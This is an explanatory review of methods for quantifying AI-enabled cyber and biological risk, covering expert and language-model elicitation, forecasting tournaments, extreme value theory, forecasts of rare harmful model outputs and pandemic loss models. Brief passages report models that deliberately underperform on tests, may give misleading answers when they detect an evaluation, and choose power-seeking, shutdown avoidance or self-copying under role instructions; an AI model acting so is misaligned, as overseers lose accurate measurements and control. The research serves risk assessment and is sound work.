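The full method followed in December 2025 in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. It used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. The best models at the time solved 55% of the tasks on Cybench and 12.5% of those on BountyBench, which is a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

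The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine worked on only one of the models, in which a criminal group locks a small company's files, steals copies and demands a ransom. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of difficulty, twice, with a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates. SaferAI estimates that the work for one model takes up to a month, part-time.

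The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while damage has no upper limit. The disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. In the combined distribution, a few very high estimates pulled the average above the middle half of the results.

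Experts whose answers are far from the group's should be less certain, if they take their colleagues' views seriously. One measure of this is the correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and their distance from the group's average. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8 among the nine experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some hardly accounted for being outliers. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it. Another gave the same estimate for a factor at every level of AI ability.

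### Language models as experts

For the other eight models, the researchers replaced the panel with a language model. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five fictional cybersecurity specialists and had it produce estimates as each of them. One human expert then checked the estimates for implausible values.

For the ransomware model, which the human panel also assessed, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps also multiply, so if the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were all 70% lower, the total would be 37 times lower. In practice, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the language model's.

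The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps because all five were the same model. They sometimes estimated that a more capable AI system would help attackers less than a weaker one would, even though they were told in the prompt that the more capable system could do everything the weaker one could.

These flaws affect the main results. In the models, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. It appeared to reduce the damage in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The reason given in the simulated experts' responses was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's, which removed some of the very large losses. That lowers the average even if a typical attack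 is just as damaging as before. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) tested panels of language models on questions with known answers and reported that their estimates correlated with measured benchmark results at 0.87 to 0.95. This is good evidence that such panels can rank cases, but not that their estimates are the right size, because estimates that were all ten times too low would still correlate perfectly with the true values.

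In their report on a workshop of 22 specialists, Jackson and colleagues describe using AI systems to estimate AI risk as circular, because a flaw shared by the estimating system and the system being assessed could affect both the danger and the estimate. A model that detects the purpose of the exercise might also give misleading answers. Policymakers may trust a human panel more than a simulated one, even if both are equally accurate.

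### Estimating the parts or the total

A commenter on SaferAI's online summary, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, questioned whether splitting the problem helps at all. The commenter suggested describing a new AI model to cybersecurity experts in detail and asking them directly how much damage it would cause in a year. The experts could then allow for effects that the multiplication leaves out, such as profitable attacks attracting more attackers and heavy losses leading companies to spend more on defence.

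SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, that studies from the 1980s and 1990s favour splitting a question into parts, and that a single total would not show where the risk comes from. It also said that narrow questions made it easier to get a panel to agree. The critic saw this as a warning sign, because experts who agree about every part but not about the total must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the modellers' choice of structure hides that disagreement.

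The critic is right that agreement on narrow questions is not a reason to trust the total. But the Cybench pilot revealed a split among the experts because they all answered the same narrow question. A direct estimate of yearly damage could have hidden that split among many other assumptions. SaferAI would like to collect both kinds of estimate and compare them, but has lacked the time and money to consult enough experts. It concedes that its models treat the factors as independent and that relying on two benchmarks is probably their main limitation. The critic doubted that benchmark scores are very informative about the potential impact of newer systems such as Claude Mythos Preview.

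### Networks that estimate whether a threshold is crossed

Many AI companies have promised extra safeguards once a model reaches some threshold, but they usually define the threshold in words, such as "meaningful uplift". To support decisions about when to add these safeguards, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that the risk has crossed a measurable threshold, with AI-assisted phishing as the example.

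A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects. Each effect has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes. Given new evidence about one part of the network, the rules of probability determine how to update the probabilities in the rest.

A regulator might want to know whether AI will at least double the number of successful phishing attacks. Suppose there is a 60% chance that criminals widely adopt AI and, independently, a 50% chance that email filters keep up.

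| Criminals adopt AI | Filters keep up | Chance of crossing the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 80% |
| Yes | Yes | 20% |
| No | Either | 5% |

The overall chance of crossing the threshold is 32%, given a 50% chance that filters are keeping up. Filters then stop most AI-written messages in a trial. This result is 90% likely if filters are keeping up and 30% likely if they are not, so the chance that they are keeping up rises to 75% and the chance of crossing the threshold falls to 23%.

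SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks, but to calculate the expected damage from a specific type of attack, assuming that defences stay as they are. Jackson and colleagues include defences in the network and ask only whether the total effect is above or below a threshold. That can be enough to decide whether to delay a release. SaferAI's models are better for finding the stage of an attack where a new defence would help most.

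These networks become hard to fill in as they grow. An effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 probabilities, most of which would have to come from experts. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a standard network can't show attackers and defenders responding to each other.

### Accuracy on rare events

Calibration is hard to check for small probabilities. Suppose an expert gives each of 100 unrelated events a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the true probability is ten times as high, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens and the error goes unnoticed. The usual scoring rule, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, barely helps. When an event does not happen, a forecast of 1 in 100 gets a penalty of 0.0001 and a forecast of 1 in 1,000 gets 0.000001, both very close to the perfect score of zero.

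The wording of the question can matter more than the respondent's knowledge. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was a few per cent when people answered in percentages, but below one in a million when they answered in odds and saw examples of other rare events.

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 is the best-known comparison of forecasters and specialists. It brought together 89 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 80 specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons and other fields. Over several months they made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams. Nobody could score forecasts for 2100, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts.

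The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at 2.1%, while the median AI specialist put it at 12%. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.4% and 3%. Months of debate, with prizes for persuasive arguments, hardly narrowed the gap.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a follow-up with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions, answerable by 2030, whose answers would bring their estimates closer, but expected one of the best to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Pooling the two estimates does not resolve the disagreement, because the result depends heavily on how they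 are averaged. The ordinary average is 10%, while the geometric mean, which averages on a logarithmic scale, is 1.5%.

By mid-2025, some of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The institute found no significant difference in overall accuracy between superforecasters and specialists, but both groups had underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. Across that question and three on AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 10%, and the specialists 25%.

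This is evidence for the specialists' view of the speed of AI progress, although four related questions are a small sample. It is weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe, because someone can expect rapid progress and still think that people will keep AI under control. A newer panel may help to separate disagreement about the speed of progress from disagreement about the risk it brings. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters estimated the risk of a catastrophe under several specified scenarios of AI progress. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* took a similar approach to biological attacks, and reports that experts' median estimate of the risk rose fivefold when they assumed that models had reached certain abilities.

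Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants thought skilled forecasters might partly make up for the shortage of people who understand both AI and a field such as biology or cybersecurity. The participants left open whether forecasters could judge technical questions, such as how much a model helps at one stage of an attack.

### Correlated inputs

Most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent, an assumption Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. A language model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so an expert who underestimates one ability is likely to underestimate the other.

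Suppose four quantities are multiplied, and each could plausibly be three times higher or lower than its best estimate. If the errors are independent, as in the bow-tie model, they partly cancel and the product is uncertain by a factor of about 9, compared with 81 if all four errors go in the same direction.

Each pair of inputs needs its own correlation estimate, so five inputs require 10 estimates and ten inputs require 45. Experts who struggle to put a number on one factor may have little idea how two are related, so adding poorly known correlations could make a model worse. Many workshop participants doubted that detailed models were worthwhile with such sparse data. Modellers can also account for correlations by combining strongly related inputs into one, or by adding a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, that affects several stages.

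Every estimate in SaferAI's method depends on benchmark scores. If testers fail to bring out a model's full abilities, or the model deliberately underperforms, the scores will be too low, and so will the risk estimates for every scenario. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to affect the results more than any other input once modellers include it.

### Checking a model without a catastrophe

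Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes. The workshop did not settle what should count as sufficient validation without them.

Modellers can check how much a result changes when they vary its inputs. If doubling an uncertain input hardly changes the total, an error in that input matters little. They can also compare models with different structures. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly damage but identify the same defence as the one that would reduce it most, which may be all a decision requires. Agreement is weaker evidence when the models rely on the same experts or benchmarks.

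Researchers can test parts of a risk model with uplift studies, which compare how well novices complete a task with and without AI. SaferAI hopes to publish its predictions before the results of such studies come out, so that it can't adjust its estimates afterwards. An uplift study could check the estimated success rate at one stage of an attack, but not the estimated number of criminals who will try, and nobody can run a realistic trial of a state's best hackers attacking another government.

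Crime data could test the estimated number of attempts. One of SaferAI's models predicts that ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise substantially once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, by enough for security companies to notice. The model is probably wrong if no rise appears, but the cause of any rise would be hard to establish because AI systems improve every few months and criminals may be using several at once.

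## Extreme value theory and rare model outputs

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics used to estimate the probability of events larger than any on record. It extrapolates from the largest events that have happened, so it relies less on judgement than expert elicitation does. Dutch engineers used records of the highest sea levels to decide how high and strong to build dykes (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020, *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*). Insurers and banks use it for storms and market crashes, and AI researchers have begun to use it to forecast the worst outputs of language models.

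### Excesses over a threshold

The method deliberately ignores most of the data, because small floods reveal little about huge ones. An analyst chooses a high threshold *u* and keeps only the events above it. According to the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, proved in the 1970s, the sizes of these events then follow nearly the same family of curves for a very wide class of processes, and the match improves as the threshold rises. The family is the generalized Pareto distribution. For an event that has already exceeded *u*, the probability that it also exceeds some larger size *x* is approximately

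(1 + ξ(*x* − *u*)/β)^(−1/ξ)

Multiplying this probability by the share of all events that exceed *u* gives the probability that any given event exceeds *x*. The scale parameter β sets the typical size of the excess over *u*. The shape parameter ξ determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger.

If ξ is negative, events have a maximum possible size. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−(*x* − *u*)/β), and events become about 2.7 times rarer each time *x* increases by β. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with exponent α = 1/ξ. The variance is infinite when ξ is 0.5 or more, and the mean is also infinite when ξ is 1 or more.

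When a loss distribution has an infinite mean, each loss is still finite, but the average of a growing record never settles because every so often a new loss is large enough to push the average up again. The average of past losses is then a poor estimate of future ones, however long the record.

### One record, two shapes

Suppose a region has ten storms in 50 years that each cost more than $10 million. The losses, in millions, are 11, 12, 14, 16, 19, 23, 30, 41, 65 and 150. The table compares two curves, one with a shape of 0.5 and one with a shape of 1. Each uses the β that best fits these losses, which is 14.6 for the first curve and 11 for the second.

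| Loss greater than | In the record | Shape 0.5 | Shape 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Once in 10 years | Once in 9 years | Once in 10 years |
| $100 million | Once in 50 years | Once in 83 years | Once in 46 years |
| $1 billion | Never | Once in 6,100 years | Once in 460 years |
| $10 billion | Never | Once in 590,000 years | Once in 4,600 years |

The ten losses are about 1.2 times as probable under the first curve as under the second, which is almost no reason to prefer either. But the curves differ by a factor of 13 at $1 billion and about 130 at $10 billion. The first implies an average loss of $39 million per storm, close to the recorded average of $38 million, while the second implies an infinite average.

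The estimate of the shape improves slowly with more data. Its standard error is roughly (1 + ξ)/√*k*, where *k* is the number of events above the threshold. With ten storms and a shape of 0.5, the standard error is almost 0.5. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 225 storms, or more than a thousand years of records. The analyst could get more events by lowering the threshold, but the theorem's approximation may be less accurate there.

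### Epidemics with an infinite mean

Cirillo and Taleb collected death tolls for 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. Three of the 72 (the Plague of Justinian, the Black Death and the 1918 influenza) account for nearly three quarters of the deaths.

Cirillo and Taleb set the threshold at 200,000 deaths, which left 25 epidemics, and estimated a shape parameter of 1.62. That value implies an infinite mean, which is impossible because an epidemic can't kill more people than are alive, so they call the mean "apparently" infinite. Before fitting the curve, they rescaled the death tolls so that the world's population, 7.7 billion, moved to infinity while tolls far below it hardly changed. They then converted the results back to deaths. The average toll of epidemics above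 the threshold came out at 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record, because the fitted curve includes disasters larger than any that have happened.

They also varied every death toll at random by up to 20%, or dropped up to seven epidemics, and the estimated shape stayed above 1 each time. But the standard error was 0.52, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.6 and includes shapes below 1, for which the mean is finite. The record also listed COVID-19 at 133,500 deaths, the figure in April 2020, so a pandemic that went on to kill many millions fell below the threshold.

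*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) points out that epidemic deaths can have such a heavy tail that their mean is undefined, even when the growth rate has a thin tail. Suppose an outbreak starts with *L* deaths and ends with *L* × e^*g*, where *g* is its total growth. Modest differences in *g* then produce enormous differences in deaths. If *g* follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.6, the final toll follows a power law with a shape of exactly 1.6.

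Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, disputes the infinite mean. He found that a log-normal distribution, whose mean is finite, fit the same 72 death tolls well. Data simulated from that distribution also passed the graphical checks that Cirillo and Taleb had used as evidence of an infinite mean. A power law adequately described only the 21 largest epidemics, and its exponent kept rising with the threshold, as it would if the true distribution were log-normal.

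The disagreement has a limited effect on the probabilities. With the published parameters, the chance that an epidemic on this scale kills more than 100 million people is between 1.5% and 2% on either curve. The chance that it kills more than a billion is about 0.4% on Cirillo and Taleb's curve and 0.25% on Corral's. The curves differ most at death tolls that exceed the world's population.

### Four centuries of epidemics

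*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) uses a longer list, of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. The list excludes later epidemics because vaccines and new treatments had changed how epidemics end. The paper measures intensity as deaths per year divided by world population, and estimates a shape parameter of 1.40.

To turn this curve into yearly probabilities, they also needed the number of new epidemics per year, which varied ninefold over the period. If a single epidemic has probability *F* of staying below some intensity, all *n* epidemics in a year stay below it with probability *F*^*n*. They averaged *F*^*n* over the yearly counts from 2000 to 2019 to estimate the present risk. Because the counts changed so much, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza was expected once every 181 years around 1918, but is expected only once every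 877 years today. A standard method that assumes a constant rate gives an interval of 235 years.

These are corrected figures. The journal published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) nineteen months after the article. The researchers' data page, *A Global Epidemics Dataset (1500-2020)* (2021), attributes the revised probabilities to an error in the computer code.

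| Estimate | As first published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Interval between epidemics as intense as 1918 | 400 years | 877 years |
| Interval between epidemics as intense as COVID-19 | 59 years | 129 years |
| The same, if no one had acted to slow COVID-19 | 209 years | 523 years |
| Chance of the unslowed version in a 100-year life | 38% | 17% |
| The same, if new diseases emerge three times as often | 76% | 44% |

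Before the correction, a World Economic Forum (2021) article on the study had already repeated the old numbers, giving a 2% yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 and applying the 38% to people born in 2000. The corrected journal text still has 38% in its opening summary. The corrected yearly chance of a pandemic of COVID-19's intensity is about 0.8%, roughly a third of the chance that simulated outbreaks suggest for a pandemic with its death toll.

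The original 95% interval for the recurrence time of an epidemic like 1918 was 332 to 489 years, well below the corrected estimate of 877. Marani and colleagues had calculated such intervals by randomly changing each historical intensity by up to 50%, which allowed for poor records but not for a mistake in the calculation. The correction did not change the fitted shape.

### Forecasting a model's worst answer

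A developer may test a language model on a thousand requests before deploying it to answer billions. A test with no harmful answers supports only the weak bound given by the rule of three. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each request by measuring how close the model came to producing a harmful answer.

A language model's output is partly random, so the same request can be refused a thousand times and then get a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer to a given request its elicitation probability. Two requests that were both refused in testing may have very different probabilities, such as 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion. Most of the danger usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities.

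The researchers rank the test requests by elicitation probability *p* and convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, fit a straight line and extend it. In an invented example, the worst of 100 requests has a probability of 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000), and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻² (1 in 100), so the exponent halves when the number of requests grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 requests will have a probability of 10⁻¹ (1 in 10), and the worst of 100,000 will have one of 10^(−0.5) (about 1 in 3).

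Fitting a straight line amounts to assuming that the scores have a shape parameter of zero. This avoids estimating the shape from ten points, but if the assumption is wrong, any resulting error grows with the length of the extrapolation. Jones and colleagues justify the assumption partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training.

For the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained without refusals wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They also forecast how often that probability would exceed a set threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful answer in up to 500,000 requests. They compared the method with a log-normal curve fitted to all the test scores.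 The table gives the average errors, calculated on a logarithmic scale.

| Forecast | Tail method | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among the new requests | 50-fold | 230-fold |
| Share of requests above a set probability | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 20-fold | 330-fold |

Fitting only the tail worked much better than extrapolating from typical requests. The tail method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Given the average error, the other 28% must have missed by more than a thousandfold on average, but many of the probabilities were so small that even such a miss made little practical difference. Of the forecasts that used 900 requests to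 predict the risk from 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

They also tested whether instructions that assign a model a role, such as health assistant, could make it choose harmful actions. They used 100,000 sets of instructions and multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points on questions where no instructions in the test sample had made the harmful choice more likely than the alternative, which are the cases where a developer needs a forecast. A model may also act differently as an agent than it does when choosing between two written options.

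### Sampling from a less safe copy

Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one particular sentence, which a computer can calculate directly. In practice, a harmful answer can be worded in many ways, and estimating their total probability by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, 500 attempts have only about a 5% chance of producing a harmful answer.

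Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of answers needed by using importance sampling, an established way to study rare events. They alter a model's internal activity to make a less safe copy, collect answers from the copy and have another model judge which are harmful. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The sum of these weights, divided by the total number of answers collected, estimates the original model's probability of giving a harmful answer.

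Suppose half of the copy's 500 answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each harmful one. The original's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer is then 250 × (1/5,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. The method works best when the copy gives harmful answers often enough to provide examples but is otherwise similar to the original. If the two differ too much, a few answers with huge weights dominate the estimate.

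The researchers tested the method on 313 harmful requests and five small open models. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates based on 10,000 ordinary samples per request. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the model gave 10,000 random answers to each.

That second figure depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. If a judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of the requests. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. Their method also requires access to a model's internal parameters, which developers have but most outside testers do not. They tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering.

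Another model then reworded 309 of the requests 25 times each, with no attempt to trick the target model. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability for the model Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000, which is large enough to check by ordinary sampling. The original figure is too small to confirm that way.

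Estimates for 30% of these rewordings accurately predicted the highest risks among the other 70%. This test was much easier than Jones and colleagues' because the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first, and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both. Angell and colleagues used the observed spread of probabilities without extending the tail, but suggest that their estimates could replace the single sentences in the earlier method.

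### When the extrapolation fails

Both methods assume that future requests will resemble the test requests. A developer can make this more plausible by drawing the test requests from real use, but people find new uses for a model after its release. The large effect of harmless rewording suggests that even small changes in how people ask could matter.

The forecasts also assume that the test has reached the tail. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is of an unusual kind that always gets a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of including none, in which case its ten highest scores won't reflect them. A million requests will include about ten. Epidemic forecasts have the same weakness, because a curve fitted to natural outbreaks uses no data on engineered pathogens. A developer that goes from 1,000 tests to a billion requests extrapolates across six orders of magnitude, while Jones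 and colleagues checked at most three. They describe the additional extrapolation as slight on a logarithmic plot, but the storm example shows how far two curves can diverge beyond the data. They also found that their forecasts tended to overestimate more over longer extrapolations.

The third assumption is that attackers do not adapt. The simulated attackers wrote their requests in advance, whereas real attackers learn from the replies. Real requests therefore do not come from a fixed distribution, and the number of requests received is a poor guide to how bad the worst one will be.

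### From a harmful answer to a catastrophe

Even a perfect forecast of harmful answers would cover only one step towards a disaster. If a model receives a billion requests a day and gives usable instructions for making a toxic substance once in every 100 million, it gives ten such answers a day. For any of them to lead to mass deaths, it must reach someone who wants to kill and contain information they could not easily have found elsewhere, whereas some of the facts that Jones and colleagues tested are in ordinary encyclopaedias. The person must then get the materials, do the work correctly and avoid being caught.

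An AI agent can cause harm more directly, but safeguards such as the monitors and backup in the earlier database example may still prevent it. In both cases, the forecast frequency can be an input to an event tree, but the remaining branches need their own estimates.

Cirillo and Taleb extrapolated the number of deaths, so their curve covers both the probability of an epidemic and its severity. The AI forecasts extrapolate the probability of a type of output. This probability cannot exceed 100% and does not measure damage. Estimating the tail of AI losses the same way as epidemic deaths would require dozens of large, well-documented losses from comparable systems, and no such record exists.

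## Pandemic loss models and AI-assisted biological attacks

A curve fitted to past death tolls ignores how diseases spread. Pandemic modellers use what is known about transmission to simulate outbreaks that have never happened, which gives them thousands of large events instead of a few dozen. Researchers have since estimated the risk of AI-assisted biological attacks in the same terms, as a yearly probability and an expected death toll. To do this, they need to know how often people decide to attack, which is much harder to estimate than how often diseases jump from animals to people, the rate used in pandemic models.

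### Simulating the missing outbreaks

In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav and colleagues begin with spillover, the passage of a disease from animals to people, and use historical data to set its frequency. In their model, new pandemic influenza viruses appear between 5 and 135 years apart, while coronaviruses like MERS, a severe disease that people can catch from camels, spill over 15 to 26 times a year. They use maps that combine animal habitats, social conditions and past outbreaks to determine where each outbreak is likely to start.

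The computer then draws the properties of the disease at random from plausible ranges, including how easily it spreads and what share of infected people die. It simulates the disease spreading through the world's population, including by travel. Some countries detect the outbreak and respond sooner than others, and a vaccine may arrive after about a year.

Two of the simulated pandemics spread almost equally easily at first, but one kills 12 million people and the other 83 million. The first starts in Canada and kills 1.7% of those infected, and health authorities notice it after 5 deaths. The second starts in Turkey and kills 4.5%, and they notice it after 25 deaths. Control measures reduce the number of people each case infects to just below one in the first pandemic, but only to just above one in the second.

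Madhav and colleagues simulated 100,000 versions of next year in this way. To get an exceedance curve, they sorted them from most deaths to fewest. The 1,000th had about 68 million deaths, so the chance of a toll at least that high is 1,000 in 100,000, or 1% a year. The table gives other points on the curve for respiratory diseases.

| Yearly probability | Deaths, at least |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.6 million |
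| 2% | 35 million |
| 1% | 68 million |
| 0.1% | 220 million |

Deaths average 2.5 million a year, and 68% of them come from the 1.4% of outbreaks that kill more than 50 million people each. Half of the outbreaks kill only about 120 people each.

The modellers checked the simulation against the 2009 influenza pandemic, and in most countries the simulated peak came within a few weeks of the real one. This supports the model of travel and transmission, but it can't test the chance of a pandemic that kills 220 million people. The published 95% interval for that death toll, 190 to 300 million, covers only the error from simulating a limited number of years. Simulating more years would narrow the interval even if the model's assumptions were wrong. Madhav and colleagues point out that an extreme pandemic might lead to drastic controls that save many lives, or to a collapse of society that causes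 many more deaths.

They also tested which inputs matter most. The number of people each case infects at the start had the strongest correlation with outbreak size, at 0.41. They describe the timing of control measures and vaccines as strong influences too, but their published coefficients for both are close to zero.

### Two ways to count the dead

Madhav and colleagues estimate a 2 to 3% yearly chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, whose toll they take as 6.5 million deaths. The Center for Global Development's summary page gives a higher chance, 4.2%, for a respiratory pandemic that kills about 10 million people. On a single curve, reaching 10 million deaths cannot be more likely than reaching 6.5 million, so the two percentages must come from different curves.

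The modellers made two versions of their simulated record. One counts every death that the disease directly causes, and the other counts only the deaths that health authorities would detect and report. The 2 to 3% comes from the reported version, because 6.5 million is the number of COVID-19 deaths that countries had reported by the end of 2022. The 4.2% chance of at least 10 million deaths comes from the version that counts every death.

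Madhav and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 directly killed 11 to 12 million people in 2020 and 2021. On the curve for all deaths, a toll of that size has about a 4% chance of occurring each year, equivalent to once in 25 years. The remaining gap between 4% and 2 to 3% suggests that the model assumes deaths are reported less completely than they were for COVID-19.

The choice of version matters even more for a pandemic as severe as the 1918 influenza, which would kill at least 87 million people in today's population. The yearly chance of such an event is below 0.001% in the reported version and more than 0.6% in the version with all deaths. Historians who estimated the 1918 toll tried to count all the dead, so the second figure seems the better comparison.

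### Scores without probabilities

Health agencies also have to decide which animal viruses to prepare for before any of them causes a pandemic. The *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool* page of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) explains how the agency ranks influenza viruses that do not yet circulate in people. Specialists score each virus from 1 to 10 on ten features, such as how many people it has infected, how well it spreads between laboratory animals and how much immunity people already have.

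The agency combines these scores into two weighted averages: an emergence score for whether the virus could start to spread easily between people, and an impact score for how much harm it would do if it did. Disease severity has the largest weight in the impact score, 29%, but only 2% in the emergence score. A score below 4 counts as low risk, and 8 or more as high. CDC (2024) rated an H5N1 bird flu virus from a patient in Texas as a moderate risk, similar to earlier H5N1 viruses.

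The method also shows how much missing data could change a score. When a new H7N9 bird flu virus appeared in China in 2013, nobody yet knew how well it spread between laboratory animals. The agency calculated the emergence score with the lowest possible value for that feature, a moderate value and the highest, and got 5.2, 6.4 and 7.0, all moderate risk. A month later, with better data, the score was 6.4.

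The tool is meant to help officials decide which vaccines to develop first and which studies to fund. CDC states that it cannot predict the next pandemic. A virus that scores 6 is not twice as likely to cause a pandemic as one that scores 3, and neither score can be converted into a yearly probability. Officials also consider factors other than the score. In one comparison of H5N1 viruses, they chose a vaccine strain that did not have the highest score, partly because of production deadlines and contracts.

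AI companies also use capability thresholds to guide decisions, often without estimating how many deaths a model might cause. Unlike the influenza tool, however, a threshold such as "meaningful uplift" has no published weights and does not separate the chance of a pandemic from its severity.

Adding up scores would also be a poor way to assess an attack. In a weighted average, high scores on nine features can make up for a low score on the tenth. An attack that requires several steps fails if any one of them is impossible, so the probabilities of the steps have to be multiplied.

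### A model of attacks by individuals

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses multiplication to estimate the risk that one person or a very small group causes an epidemic with an engineered virus. The model leaves out states, larger organisations and weapons such as anthrax. Its six factors are:

- the number of people with enough education and money
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
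- the share of those who could also overcome obstacles outside the laboratory, such as detection by the police
- the share of capable people who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release grows into an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths, which Righetti puts at 20%
- the number of deaths in such an epidemic, about 2.5 million

The first four factors differ between three groups of people. Arrows in the table show how Righetti changes values if AI crosses two thresholds. The last row is the product of the rows above it.

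| Factor | PhDs in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could overcome other obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try each year, per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected attacks per 100 years | 0.6 → 1.2 | 0.2 → 4.4 | 0.07 → 1.3 |

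Before AI crosses the thresholds, the biologists account for about 70% of the expected attacks, although they are fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the people in the model. Afterwards, the graduates account for more than 60%. Most of the risk that AI adds therefore comes from helping the graduates, a much larger group, do what few of them could do before.

One threshold requires a randomised trial in which AI enables an additional 10 in 100 graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. The other requires a panel of national security specialists to give AI-assisted attack plans an average score of 7 out of 9. Teams with only internet access scored 3.5 in an earlier study.

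Meeting the second threshold does not change the share who could overcome other obstacles, because Righetti assumes that the lower natural ability of the additional people who get that far roughly offsets the benefit of better plans. Righetti also assumes that easier access would tempt more people to try, and so doubles the rate of attempts for the two larger groups. Neither trial would measure this effect. Without the doubling, the table's entries would give a yearly epidemic risk of 0.8% instead of 1.4%.

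### Medians, averages and reviewers

Righetti's published results come from a Monte Carlo simulation and differ from the products of the table's entries.

| Result | Before | After AI crosses both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, from the table | 0.17% | 1.4% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, simulated | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths per year, simulated | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

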